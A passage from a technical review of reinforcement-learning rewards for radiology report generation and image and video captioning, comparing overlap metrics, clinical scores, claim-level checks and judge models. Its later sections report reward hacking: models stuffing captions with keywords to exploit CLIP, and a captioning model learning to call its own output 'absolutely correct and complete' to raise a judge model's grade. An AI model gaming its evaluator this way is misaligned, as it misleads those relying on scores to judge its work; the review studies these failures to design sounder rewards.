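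With the clinical reward, the findings in the generated reports were more trustworthy, but the reports left out more of what the radiologist had found. This follows from the formula. If a model gives a disease a 40% probability, reporting it earns 0.4 on average and leaving it out earns 0.6. Most conditions are absent in most patients, so leaving a condition out usually earns more. Liu, Hsu and colleagues also attribute the low recall to their reward and suggest that a different one could favour recall where missing a disease is more dangerous.

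CIDEr was meant to keep the reports readable. On the smaller IU X-Ray collection, dropping it from the reward cut the CIDEr score from 1.424 to 0.707 and left accuracy practically unchanged. No readers were asked to rate fluency, and CIDEr is a doubtful substitute for their ratings. Deleting duplicate sentences made the reports more readable but slightly lowered the overlap scores.

One of the researchers, a former clinician, read a sample of the reports and judged that neither the model with both rewards nor an earlier system described most findings well, especially when the patient was ill.

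### Entities and relations

Counting agreement on a few conditions ignores most of a report's content. Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, compared all the medical terms in the two reports, such as diseases and body parts. Their entity reward is an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

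$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, so leaving out findings lowers the reward. But "no left pleural effusion" and "left pleural effusion" contain the same medical terms, so the reward counts them as a match. A second version therefore uses an entailment classifier and gives no credit for a term if its sentence contradicts the most similar sentence in the other report.

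They combined three losses:

$$L = 0.01\, L_{\text{XE}} + 0.495\, L_{\text{BERTScore}} + 0.495\, L_{\text{fact}}$$

BERTScore compares words using vectors from a language model, so it can give credit for synonyms. Clinical F1 uses CheXbert, a neural successor to CheXpert, to measure agreement with the radiologist on five common conditions. All models trained on 152,173 MIMIC-CXR reports, and IU X-Ray was used only for testing. In the models without a fact reward, the other reward had a weight of 0.99.

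| Rewards used with cross-entropy | MIMIC-CXR: CIDEr | MIMIC-CXR: clinical F1 | IU X-Ray: CIDEr | IU X-Ray: clinical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 44.7 | 64.4 | 37.8 |
| CIDEr | 67.0 | 50.6 | 97.2 | 32.2 |
| BERTScore | 58.4 | 54.9 | 87.3 | 47.2 |
| BERTScore + entities | 49.2 | 56.7 | 99.6 | 48.3 |
| BERTScore + entities, with contradiction check | 50.9 | 56.7 | 103.4 | 47.8 |

Higher CIDEr scores did not come with more accurate diagnoses. On IU X-Ray, training on CIDEr raised the CIDEr score by half but made the diagnoses worse. On MIMIC-CXR, the models with the best diagnoses scored at least 16 points lower on CIDEr than the model trained on CIDEr.

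Most of the clinical gain over the CIDEr-trained model came from BERTScore. The entity rewards added less than two points of F1 on MIMIC-CXR and about one on IU X-Ray. The contradiction check raised precision on MIMIC-CXR from 46.3% to 50.3% but lowered recall from 73.2% to 65.1%.

Two radiologists compared 100 reports from the BERTScore model with those of an earlier system, using the original report as the standard. They preferred the BERTScore model in 36.5% of cases and the earlier system in 12.0%, and saw no difference in the rest. The two systems also had different architectures, and the radiologists didn't judge any model trained on the entity rewards.

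Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, replaced the general medical terms with RadGraph, a scheme for X-ray reports with a network trained on radiologists' annotations. RadGraph marks body parts, observations and the relations between them, and labels each observation present, absent or uncertain. Their best reward is the F1 score over each term, its label, and whether it has any relation to another term. They kept the weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01.

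With this reward, clinical F1 on MIMIC-CXR rose from 44.8 after cross-entropy training to 62.2. BLEU also rose slightly, from 10.5 to 11.4, so factual accuracy can improve without lowering n-gram overlap. On average, two radiologists who saw the X-rays preferred these reports to those from the entity reward with the contradiction check.

A stricter reward worked less well, with clinical F1 reaching only 51.4. It gave credit for a relation only if the relation had the right type and connected the right terms, so partly correct relations earned nothing. Only 20.4% of the model's relations met that standard. Delbrouck and colleagues suggest that the reward was too restrictive for the model to learn from.

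They kept BERTScore and cross-entropy because a model trained only on terms and relations could produce ungrammatical strings such as "pleural cardiopulmonary cardiopulmonary atelectasis".

### Clinical rewards with GRPO

Later systems kept the clinical reward terms and changed the training method. *Longitudinal Data and a Semantic Similarity Reward for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2023) used CXR-BERT, a language model for radiology text, to measure similarity in meaning. By 2026, several groups were training report generators with GRPO.

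Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, combined a clinical score with an overlap score but trained on them in sequence:

$$r = F_1(\text{CheXbert labels}) + \gamma\, \text{BLEU-2}$$

In the first phase $\gamma$ is zero, so only the diagnoses count. In the second it is small and positive, to improve fluency without losing diagnostic accuracy. The method also gives more of the advantage to words that matter for the diagnosis, so "effusion" counts for more than "there is". One way it identifies these words is with TF-IDF, the rarity weighting behind CIDEr, computed over the reports sampled for the same X-ray. The system reached a clinical F1 of 0.516 on MIMIC-CXR using a fifth of the available data for reinforcement learning.

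UniRG, from Microsoft, has the most extensive human evaluation of these systems. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, trained it on more than 560,000 studies, also in two steps. The first reward is

$$r_1 = 0.370\,\text{BERTScore} + 0.253\,\text{SembScore} + 0.377\,\text{RadGraph-F1}$$

SembScore compares the two reports' CheXbert labels for 14 conditions. The weights come from RadCliQ, a composite metric that agrees with human judgment better than its single components do. The second step adds a language model's count of clinical errors, $E$:

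$$r_2 = r_1 + \frac{0.5}{E + 1}$$

Removing the only error from a report raises this reward by 0.25, but reducing the number of errors from five to four raises it by less than 0.02. The formula therefore rewards correcting a nearly perfect report much more than improving one with many errors.

Both parts of the design helped. Training on BLEU alone led to a clearly worse RadCliQ score. Without the error count in the reward, the number of errors fluctuated during training instead of falling consistently.

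Four radiologists rated reports from UniRG and three other systems from 1 to 5, with the X-rays in front of them.

| System | Factual accuracy | Completeness | Overall | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 3.81 | 3.38 | 3.41 | 3.33 |
| MedVersa | 3.88 | 3.54 | 3.56 | 3.11 |
| GPT-5 | 3.77 | 3.81 | 3.77 | 2.58 |
| UniRG | **4.32** | **3.98** | **3.92** | **2.49** |

UniRG came first in every column, with its largest lead in factual accuracy. Omissions remained its main weakness, as the radiologists counted 0.875 clinically significant omissions on average and 0.292 false findings. The systems differ in training data and size, and the radiologists didn't rate versions of UniRG trained with other rewards, so we can't tell from the ratings how much the reward contributed.

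Other papers question what these rewards compare. *SDR* (2026) treats the findings in a report as an unordered set because they don't necessarily build on one another. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that earlier rewards check only the finished report, so a model can reach a correct conclusion through faulty reasoning.

### Which term did which job?

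The added rewards that improved accuracy mostly treat a text as an unordered collection of objects, medical terms or diagnoses, so they can score a list of keywords as highly as a sentence. Training therefore needs something else to keep the sentences well formed. These experiments used CIDEr, BERTScore, a grammar classifier or a little cross-entropy training. An overlap metric can do this more easily than it can judge facts, because it only has to favour normal phrasing.

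The evidence for this division of labour between rewards is strongest for captions, where training with a CLIP reward but no grammar term produced ungrammatical text. In the medical studies, researchers mostly inferred readability from overlap scores. These scores are weak evidence of readability, since the news summaries with the highest ROUGE scores were the least readable.

The wording term can probably be small when the model already writes well. UniRG needed no reward for format because its model produced well-structured reports after imitation training. The system of Lu, Yuan and colleagues had no wording term during its first phase. But neither result shows how long a model can train on clinical scores alone before its writing gets worse.

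### Can a model game a learned fact checker?

A learned checker also makes errors, and training can exploit them just as it exploits those of an overlap metric. CLIP is the clearest measured case. In *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024) trained one captioning model on several rewards and counted the repeated words in each caption. PAC-S is a version of the CLIP score fine-tuned on cleaner data, and Self-Cap is their own reward.

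| Reward | CIDEr | CLIP score | Repeated words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy only) | 112.4 | 0.755 | 1.5 |
| CIDEr | 129.0 | 0.757 | 1.4 |
| CLIP | 1.1 | 0.851 | 11.2 |
| PAC-S | 40.7 | 0.810 | 5.1 |
| Self-Cap | 81.4 | 0.800 | 2.6 |

Training with CLIP as the reward produced the highest CLIP score, but the captions barely resembled human ones. Moratelli and colleagues explain that CLIP matches the objects in a picture well but largely ignores word order and grammar, and that it favours longer texts. A captioning model can therefore raise its score by adding relevant words in any order.

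CLIPScore recognised corrected captions well, but that test didn't reveal this problem because its captions didn't include the kind of text that training on CLIP produces.

Self-Cap uses these failures to repair the checker. The researchers first let captioning models exploit CLIP and PAC-S, then fine-tuned CLIP to give the resulting captions low scores, and trained a new captioning model with the corrected CLIP as its reward. This model scored 81.4 on CIDEr, compared with 41.2 when CLIP was fine-tuned on human captions corrupted by hand. The checker apparently has to be trained on errors that models really make. The Self-Cap model still repeated more words than one trained on CIDEr, and nobody rated its captions.

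A second checker can miss the same problem as the first. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the matching network picked the right picture for 79.8% of captions from the model with λ = 10 and 74.3% of human captions, even though people found the human captions much more useful (see the earlier table). A second network with the same architecture, which wasn't used to train the captioning model, gave almost the same figures, 79.1% and 74.1%.

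In medical reports, one measured harm is that models become less cautious. The reward of Liu, Hsu and colleagues always gives 0.5 for an uncertain statement about a condition. When the radiologist's report is definite, a model that assigns a disease a probability above 0.5 gets a higher reward on average by stating the disease as a fact than by expressing uncertainty.

RadGraph has a separate label for uncertain observations, but the model trained on it still stopped expressing uncertainty. Its recall for uncertain observations fell from 3.0% after cross-entropy training to zero, and it turned 30% of the words that radiologists had marked as uncertain into definite statements. In an example from Miura and colleagues, their own system reported that mild edema (fluid in the lungs) was present when the radiologist had written that it "cannot be excluded".

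To avoid overusing its error counter, UniRG added a penalty in the second step for moving too far from the model produced by the first. According to the error counter, 14.8% of UniRG's reports had four or more errors, compared with 32.3% of MedVersa's. The radiologists, who judged a different set of reports, also found fewer errors in UniRG's, but the average was only a fifth lower, at 2.49 against 3.11.

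## What do separate rewards for accuracy, coverage and fluency achieve?

A program can check an X-ray report against a fixed list of conditions, but no such list exists for general photographs, which can show anything. In 2025 and 2026, several groups found ways to score long captions without counting shared n-grams. They split each caption into single claims, asked questions that it should answer, or wrote a checklist for each picture, and they had language models do the grading.

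### Three benchmarks that measure different things

To compute DCScore, Ye, Zeng and colleagues start from 400 pictures with thorough human descriptions. Human experts split each description into its smallest self-contained claims, and a language model does the same for the generated caption. A language model then finds the claims that both have in common, and GPT-4o checks each generated claim against the picture. This gives a score for accuracy, $s_p$, and one for coverage, $s_r$:

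$$s_p = \frac{|P_{\text{true}}|}{|P|}, \qquad s_r = \frac{|Q| + |P_{\text{true}} \setminus Q|}{|O| + |P_{\text{true}} \setminus Q|}$$

$P$ is the set of claims in the generated caption, $P_{\text{true}}$ is the set of those that are correct, $O$ is the set of claims in the reference, and $Q$ is the set of claims found in both the caption and the reference. F1 combines the precision and recall scores. DCScore averages two F1 values, one for all claims and one for only the claims that directly describe the picture.

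Suppose a caption makes 20 claims, 15 of them true, and 8 of the true ones match claims in a reference that contains 25. Its accuracy is 0.75 and its coverage is 15/32, or 0.47. Without credit for the seven true claims that the reference lacks, coverage would be only 0.32. It is fair to credit correct details missing from the reference, but this also lets a model raise its coverage by adding trivia. Fifty more true but trivial claims absent from the reference would raise coverage to 0.79, even though the caption would still miss 17 of the reference's 25 claims.

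CaptionQA, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a caption is useful by having a language model answer multiple-choice questions about the picture from the caption alone. The score is the share of correct answers. Bad writing doesn't lower the score as long as the model can find the answer.

In CapArena's automatic version, a vision-language model acting as judge sees a picture with two captions and picks the better one. A score below zero means a system lost more comparisons than it won. *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the judge's instructions, which are to favour precise and informative captions, penalise invented objects heavily, and ignore writing style, grammar and length.

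### Rewarding true claims and many claims

Ye, Zeng and colleagues also built a training method, FeedQuill, on the idea behind DCScore. The captioning model writes several captions for each picture, a language model splits them into claims, and several open vision-language models check each claim against the picture. The share of correct claims shows which of two captions is more accurate, and the number of claims shows which is richer. One reward model learns to predict each of these two preferences, and training uses the weighted sum of their outputs:

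$$r = c_p + 0.5\, c_r$$

Here $c_p$ is the output for accuracy and $c_r$ is the output for richness. Unlike DCScore, this reward doesn't need a reference caption. The table gives DCScores for two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model.

| Reward | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.50 | 25.55 |
| Accuracy only | 25.21 | 26.23 |
| Richness only | 10.03 | 15.11 |
| Both | **34.52** | **37.73** |

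Rewarding both richness and accuracy raised scores by 10 and 12 points. Rewarding only accuracy barely helped, and rewarding only richness more than halved the smaller model's score because nothing discouraged false claims.

DCScore works much like the reward, so it should favour FeedQuill. CHAIR, the older check for invented objects, is a more independent test, and it shows that the share of the smaller model's captions with at least one invented object fell from 47.8% to 5.1%. But FeedQuill has no term for fluency, and its richness score counts a remark about the colour of a wall the same as a statement about the main subject.

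### Can someone answer questions from the caption?

*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) rewards a caption for being useful. A large vision-language model writes multiple-choice questions about each training picture. A smaller one then tries each question with and without the picture, and the question is kept only if the model gets it right with the picture and wrong without it. This removes questions that could be answered by guessing what is usual.

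During training, the captioning model describes the picture and a small text-only model answers the questions from that description. The reward for a caption $c$ is the share of correct answers over $N$ randomly drawn questions:

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\text{answer}(c, q_k) = a_k\,\right]$$

The answering model tends to favour certain options regardless of the question, so the options are shuffled every time. The trained model averaged 47.3% on five benchmarks with $N = 1$ and 48.4% with $N = 4$. In a separate test, training with one question per picture raised the average from 40.6% to 48.0%, almost as much as training with three, apparently because the model had learned a general habit of including details.

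CapRL raised the average score of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 39.9% to 48.3% on eleven benchmarks where the answering model sees only a caption. A model from the same family with 24 times as many parameters (72 billion) also scored 48.3%. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the same reward to video.

The reward doesn't check most of the claims in a caption. If a caption contains 40 claims and the questions concern three of them, the other 37 can be false without any penalty. The reward doesn't penalize length either, and every added detail might answer a question.

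### A checklist for each picture

RubiCap, from Apple and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, replaces the questions with a rubric, a list of criteria that a caption either meets or fails. Huang and colleagues have five vision-language models describe each picture and treat a detail as correct if at least three of them mention it. Gemini 2.5 Pro compares these descriptions with a caption from the model to be trained, and writes a criterion for each thing that caption missed or got wrong. For a picture of a cake, one criterion is that the caption mentions the inscription "24 CARROT CAKE".

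Each criterion has a weight $w_m$ of 3 for a critical failure, such as a misidentified main subject, 2 for an important gap and 1 for a minor flaw. A small text-only model decides whether a new caption meets each criterion ($y_m = 1$) or not ($y_m = 0$), and the reward is

$$G(c) = \frac{\sum_m w_m\, y_m}{\sum_m w_m}$$

If the weights are 3, 2, 2 and 1, a caption that meets only the first and last criteria earns 4/8, or 0.5. The commercial models run only once, before training, and cost about $628 for 50,000 pictures.

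Training worked better with criteria written for each picture than with general ones. Captions from a 3B model trained with picture-specific criteria beat those of the untrained model in 67.6% of CapArena comparisons. The win rate was 55.6% when training used the same four general criteria, such as clarity and conciseness, for every picture. Using only one model to describe the pictures, instead of several, also lowered the win rate, to 58.2%.

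The benefit of severity weights is less certain. They raised the win rate from 64.0% to 66.4%, but Huang and colleagues report the win rate of their final configuration five times, and it ranges from 66.4% to 69.0%, a spread as large as the gain.

Huang and colleagues criticise CapRL because its questions can't penalise an error that no answer option covers. Their own reward has a similar gap. The judge doesn't see the picture, and the criteria come from mistakes the model made before training. If the model later invents an object that no criterion mentions, its reward may stay the same.

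### Partial credit for details outside the reference

Checking every claim closes that gap, but the reward must still decide what a true detail is worth when the reference doesn't mention it. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, give it half credit. Their system, CuRe, from the Chinese company Tencent, splits a video caption into claims and sorts them into categories. A large vision-language model checks each claim against the video and matches the true ones to claims from a reference written by Gemini 3.0 Pro. For each category, accuracy $p$ and coverage $r$ are

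$$p = \frac{M + 0.5\,(S - M)}{C}, \qquad r = \frac{M + 0.5\,E}{R + 0.5\,E}, \qquad E = \min(S - M,\; R - M)$$

The caption makes $C$ claims, of which $S$ are true and $M$ also match one of the reference's $R$ claims. $E$ is the number of extra true claims that can count towards coverage, capped at the number of reference claims the caption missed. After averaging over categories, the reward is $0.7p + 0.3r$, with a penalty for excessive length.

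The caption with 20 claims from the DCScore example would earn 0.524, if all its claims belonged to one category. One more claim would change this as follows:

| Added claim | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| True and in the reference | +0.025 |
| True but not in the reference | +0.001 |
| False | −0.019 |

Adding true but trivial details to a caption barely raises this reward. The limit on $E$ also stops extra details from raising this caption's coverage above 0.49, whereas DCScore's coverage could approach 1. Gao and colleagues found the limit necessary because without it the model could raise its coverage score with correct but redundant details.

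They compared several rewards on DREAM-1K, a benchmark that matches the events in a caption with those in a reference.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 31.4 | 38.8 | 34.7 |
| One score for the whole caption | 36.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 |
| Accuracy and coverage, without partial credit | 42.0 | 36.0 | 38.8 |
| CuRe, accuracy only | 43.1 | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| CuRe, coverage only | 36.4 | **39.9** | 38.1 |
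| CuRe, both | **48.2** | 36.3 | **41.4** |

On this benchmark, the full reward raised accuracy (precision) by 17 points over imitation but lowered coverage (recall) by 2.5 points. This fits the reward's weights, which favour accuracy. On VCapsBench, which uses questions about the video, coverage rose slightly, from 77.5% to 78.6%.

### Three rewards and a length gate

None of these systems has a separate reward for good writing. Ye, Saveris and colleagues added one in BalCapRL, which combines three scores between 0 and 1:

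- Accuracy is the share of the caption's claims that are both true and "pointable", meaning that a person could point to what they describe.
- Coverage is the share of the reference's claims that the caption states or implies.
- Fluency is the average of ratings for clarity, natural phrasing and coherence.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigns all three scores. The training data consists of about 90,000 pictures with references by GPT-5-mini.

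Under the pointability rule, "a red door" can earn credit, but "adds depth" can't, and neither can "happy", even if the picture shows a smiling person. The rule excludes empty praise of the composition, but also some sensible inferences. Ye, Saveris and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and for evaluation they use a looser rule that also accepts claims with visible evidence, such as a wet road with puddles. The judge may check a claim against either the picture or the reference, so a claim that repeats a mistake in the reference can also earn credit.

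The length gate sets the fluency score to zero unless the caption is between half and twice the length of the reference. The training method is GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. In the main experiments, accuracy has a weight of 0.1, and coverage and fluency each have a weight of 0.3.

The table compares BalCapRL with its base models and with earlier methods. Lengths are averages on CapArena, probably in words.

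| Model | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 23.0 | 46.4 | −94.0 | 74 |
| with BalCapRL | **36.6** | **55.4** | **−65.0** | 124 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| with CapRL | 48.6 | **82.6** | −50.6 | 403 |
| with RubiCap | 43.0 | 71.1 | −29.5 | 149 |
| with BalCapRL | **50.8** | 75.0 | **−3.8** | 175 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.0 | 74.9 | 13.7 | 136 |
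| with RubiCap | 50.5 | 76.0 | 22.7 | 176 |
| with BalCapRL | **53.4** | **79.1** | **28.5** | 192 |

BalCapRL improved all three base models on all three benchmarks. CapRL gained 12.6 points on CaptionQA, the benchmark most like its own reward, but lost 16.6 on CapArena, and its captions became three times as long.

Length alone doesn't explain that loss. Captions from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average length of 362 and scored 79.8 on CapArena, so a long caption can win if its content is good enough. CapRL's result also depends on the pictures. In Huang and colleagues' tests, its captions beat those of the same base model in 59.4% of comparisons on one set of pictures and in 45.4% on another.

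RubiCap looks weaker here than in its own paper, partly because the tests differ. Huang and colleagues limited captions to 100 words and found that RubiCap raised the 3B model's CaptionQA score by 9.5 points. Ye, Saveris and colleagues set no such limit and found a gain of 1.1 points. RubiCap may mainly teach a model which details to include in a short caption.

These captions are still unreliable despite their better scores. One test picture shows a carved pumpkin with a single triangular eye and a wide smile. The 3B model trained with BalCapRL described a triangular nose and a small round eye, and left out the mouth. CapRL's much longer caption included a piece of paper or cardboard with the number 4 on it, which is not in the human description.

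### Which parts of the reward matter?

Ye, Saveris and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time, using the 3B model and equal weights for the three rewards.

| Version | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Full method | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| No accuracy reward | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| No pointability rule | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |
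| No coverage reward | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
| Older references, by GPT-4V | 46.8 | 73.6 | −17.3 | 152 |
| No fluency reward | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
| No length gate | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 | 81 |
| Rewards summed before normalising | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |

Without the accuracy reward, the trained model's DCScore fell below the base model's, but its CapArena score hardly changed. CapArena's judge is told to penalise invented objects, so this suggests that the judge misses many errors that a claim-by-claim check finds.

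Using an accuracy reward without the pointability rule gave worse results than using no accuracy reward. The model trained this way described three stone blocks as a scene of balance and harmony. Such remarks are hard to call false, so adding them easily raises the share of true claims, but they crowd out details that could answer a question.

The coverage reward seems to add little, at least with this model. But training without it still uses the reference, because the length gate compares the caption with the reference and the accuracy judge can use it too. Training with GPT-4V's poorer references gave worse results than training with no coverage reward, which suggests that a coverage reward can hurt if its references leave out too much.

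Removing the fluency reward raised DCScore and CaptionQA slightly and lowered CapArena by 39 points. The length gate acts only through the fluency score, so removing fluency also switched off the gate, and the drop in CapArena may not be due to worse writing. The fair comparison is between the two versions without a working gate. Adding an ungated fluency reward shortened the captions from 375 to 81 and improved CapArena from −51.0 to −32.5, but it cut DCScore by 14 points. The fluency judge is instructed to penalise overloaded sentences and unnecessary detail, so saying less is an easy way to raise the fluency score. The accuracy reward also favours short captions, because they contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

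The gate's lower limit prevents this. With no lower limit and an upper limit of three times the reference length, the average caption length was only 80 and DCScore was 39.4. Adding a lower limit of half the reference length raised the average to 313 and DCScore to 54.0, but CapArena fell to −62.7. This CapArena score is worse than with no fluency reward, so much of the apparent benefit of rewarding fluency may come from the limit on length.

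A gradual penalty for captions outside the allowed range gave a DCScore of 52.7, about the same as the gate, but its captions averaged only 90 and scored lower on the other two benchmarks.

Summing the rewards before normalising made the model worse than the untrained one on every benchmark. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which the reward with the largest spread can dominate the others. The result doesn't prove that a plain sum must fail, because the experiment used equal weights and didn't search for better ones.

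### How far can these numbers be trusted?

BalCapRL reports different results for what appears to be the same setting. The full method with equal weights scores −12.0 on CapArena and 75.0 on CaptionQA in one table, but −19.0 and 75.3 in another. DCScore and length are identical, so these may be two evaluations of the same model, or one figure may be a misprint. A seven-point difference on CapArena therefore means little. This discrepancy could account for the effect of removing the coverage reward, but the effects of removing the fluency reward or summing the rewards first are much too large for it to explain.

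Differences between training runs may be larger still. As the gate's upper limit rose from three to six times the reference length, the CapArena score went from −62.7 to −54.0, then −72.0, then −36.7, an irregular pattern that is hard to explain by the limit itself.

An appendix varies the weight of the accuracy reward and keeps the other two at 0.3:

| Accuracy weight | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
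|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapArena | −13.8 | **−3.8** | −5.8 | −12.0 | −10.0 |
| DCScore | 41.2 | 50.8 | **52.8** | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| CaptionQA | 73.6 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 75.0 | **75.3** |

Including an accuracy reward mattered far more than its exact weight. A weight of 0.1 recovered nearly 10 points of DCScore, and raising it to 0.4 added about one more. The main results use 0.1, which also has the best CapArena score, so the reported gain of 30.2 points is probably due in part to selecting the weight on that benchmark. With equal weights the gain is 22 points, or 15 if −19.0 is the right figure, and either would still be a clear improvement.

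The dependence on language models as judges is harder to correct for. OpenAI models wrote the references and graded the captions in training, and an OpenAI model checks the claims for DCScore. A captioning model could therefore learn to write captions that OpenAI models rate highly and readers don't. Ye, Saveris and colleagues tried three judges in training, and the method worked with all of them. Training with the strongest judge, GPT-5.4, raised the 7B model's CapArena score from 28.5 to 41.7 but didn't help the 3B model. However, this is only a partial check because all three judges come from the same company.

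BalCapRL also combines its three rewards into a benchmark score by taking their harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a harmonic mean of 0.54. On this measure, BalCapRL training raised the 3B model from 46.2 to 49.3, while CapRL reached 47.4. The resulting ranking of captioning models was close to people's, with a correlation of 0.956, but DCScore was nearly as good at 0.943.

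Ye, Saveris and colleagues did not collect human ratings of their own models' captions. There is some human evidence for RubiCap, since experts who compared captions in pairs ranked its 7B model above all the baselines.

On each benchmark in the BalCapRL comparison, the best commercial model scored far higher than every model trained with these rewards. GPT-5.4 scored 66.5 on DCScore, 89.2 on CaptionQA and 82.2 on CapArena. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so these scores no longer represent the best available captions.

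### How captions fool a model judge

A judge that gives one overall grade is easy to build, but a captioning model can learn to exploit its biases. Xing and colleagues trained the same 3B model with two such judges, and the captions degenerated in opposite ways. One judge had been trained on many short captions and scored them higher, so the captions shrank until the model wrote only ":description". The other judge scored long answers higher, and the model produced long passages unrelated to the picture. *CapRL++* also reports reward hacking and unstable training with earlier rewards of this kind.

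Huang and colleagues found a more direct trick when they used a vision-language model to grade each caption from 0 to 10 against a reference. The 3B model learned to praise its own captions. For most test pictures, its output introduced a detailed description and then called it "absolutely correct and complete", without describing anything. Its captions won only 7.8% of comparisons with those of the untrained model. The judge receives the caption as text in its prompt, which may be why the praise raised the grade.

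Overall grades don't always fail so badly. The same judge and prompt worked for the 7B model, whose captions beat the untrained model's in 67.2% of comparisons, compared with 70.8% for RubiCap training. Without a reference in the prompt, even the 3B model reached 64.0%. In the video experiments, one score for the whole caption raised F1 by almost three points over imitation. The risk is that the same training setup can work at one model size and collapse at another, while the reward rises in both cases.

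Narrower questions leave less room for such tricks. Praise can't satisfy a criterion that requires the words on a cake, and a judge needs little skill to check it. When Huang and colleagues replaced their small text-only judge with a vision-language model ten times its size, RubiCap's win rate barely changed, going from 68.6% to 68.4%.

But a model can still add text that the questions don't test. CapRL's captions often end with a remark that the description should give a text-only model enough information to answer any question. This adds nothing about the picture, but the reward doesn't penalise it. CapRL's captions also tend to be numbered inventories that include guesses. Its caption for a weathered statue described dark spots on a stone arm as "possibly ants or insects" and a stone hand as the gloved hand of a gardener. BalCapRL's fluency reward and length gate removed the inventory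 style, but its caption for the same statue also described the hand as gloved.

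## When can an overlap metric still work as a reward for long text?

Self-praise in a caption can raise the score a judge model gives it, but not its BLEU or CIDEr score, because the praise matches nothing in the references. Overlap metrics are also fast and always give the same text the same score. These advantages are a reason to check how many of the failures described so far come from n-gram overlap itself and how many from the way researchers used it.

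Many of those failures come from small networks that had learned to write only from captions or reports, often with a single reference per text. A large pretrained language model already writes complete sentences, so the reward doesn't have to teach it grammar. Other language models can also write as many careful references as needed. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that these changes, together with better training algorithms, make BLEU a practical reward for general-purpose chat models.

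### BLEU against human preferences

They first tested how often BLEU matched people's preferences, using 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They scored both answers against references written by several language models, then checked whether people had preferred the one with the higher score. They left out ties, so guessing would be right half the time. With five references, BLEU matched people's preferences in 74.2% of cases, close to the 76.7% of a reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on human preferences. Always choosing the longer answer matched in 65.1%.

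BLEU did much worse on the detailed captions in CapArena, although ties lowered every score there. One likely reason for the difference is that many chat prompts have a correct answer with fixed wording. For example, one user asked for the world population in 2000, in English and Ukrainian. BLEU gave a higher score to the answer that labelled both languages and gave the right figure, 6.1 billion, because the labels and the number matched the reference. It did badly on mathematics, where the same result can be written in many ways.

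BLEU also makes better use of extra references than CIDEr's averaging does, because an n-gram earns full credit if any one reference contains it.

### Training chat models on BLEU

Chang and colleagues started with 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, and trained on the 5,000 for which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. People wrote just under half of the references in the full pool, and language models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. The researchers ran GRPO for one pass, sampling eight answers per prompt and limiting each answer to 512 tokens.

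The table shows average scores over four benchmarks of chat prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini grading each response from 0 to 100. The models in the two imitation rows were trained with cross-entropy on the same references.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
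| Learned reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitation, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, as many updates as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developers' own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

BLEU improved the 7B model almost as much as the learned reward model did, and the comparison with a random reward shows that the gain didn't come from GRPO alone. But imitating the references worked about as well as BLEU or better with the same number of updates. This is a serious objection to using BLEU as a reward, because imitation is simpler and doesn't require the model to write eight answers per prompt. The benchmarks therefore show that a BLEU reward can work, but not that it works better than ordinary training on the same references.

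*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), by another group, found that a Llama model trained with a strong reward model beat the published BLEU-trained Llama by roughly 13 points on open-ended benchmarks. The two models came from separate projects, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

Two co-authors of the BLEU study also compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7B models without knowing which model wrote which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer as better or tied in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. The second annotator preferred the reward-model version's answer in the remaining 47.5%, so the two models look roughly equal.

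The model trained with BLEU scored slightly higher on factual accuracy than the one trained with a reward model. An automatic checker split each answer into claims and looked them up on the web. The BLEU-trained model scored 2.0 and 3.7 points higher on two sets of questions, and the models were level on the third. However, the checker makes mistakes. In one answer, it accepted the claim that a woman was the world's oldest living person but rejected the claim that she was still alive.

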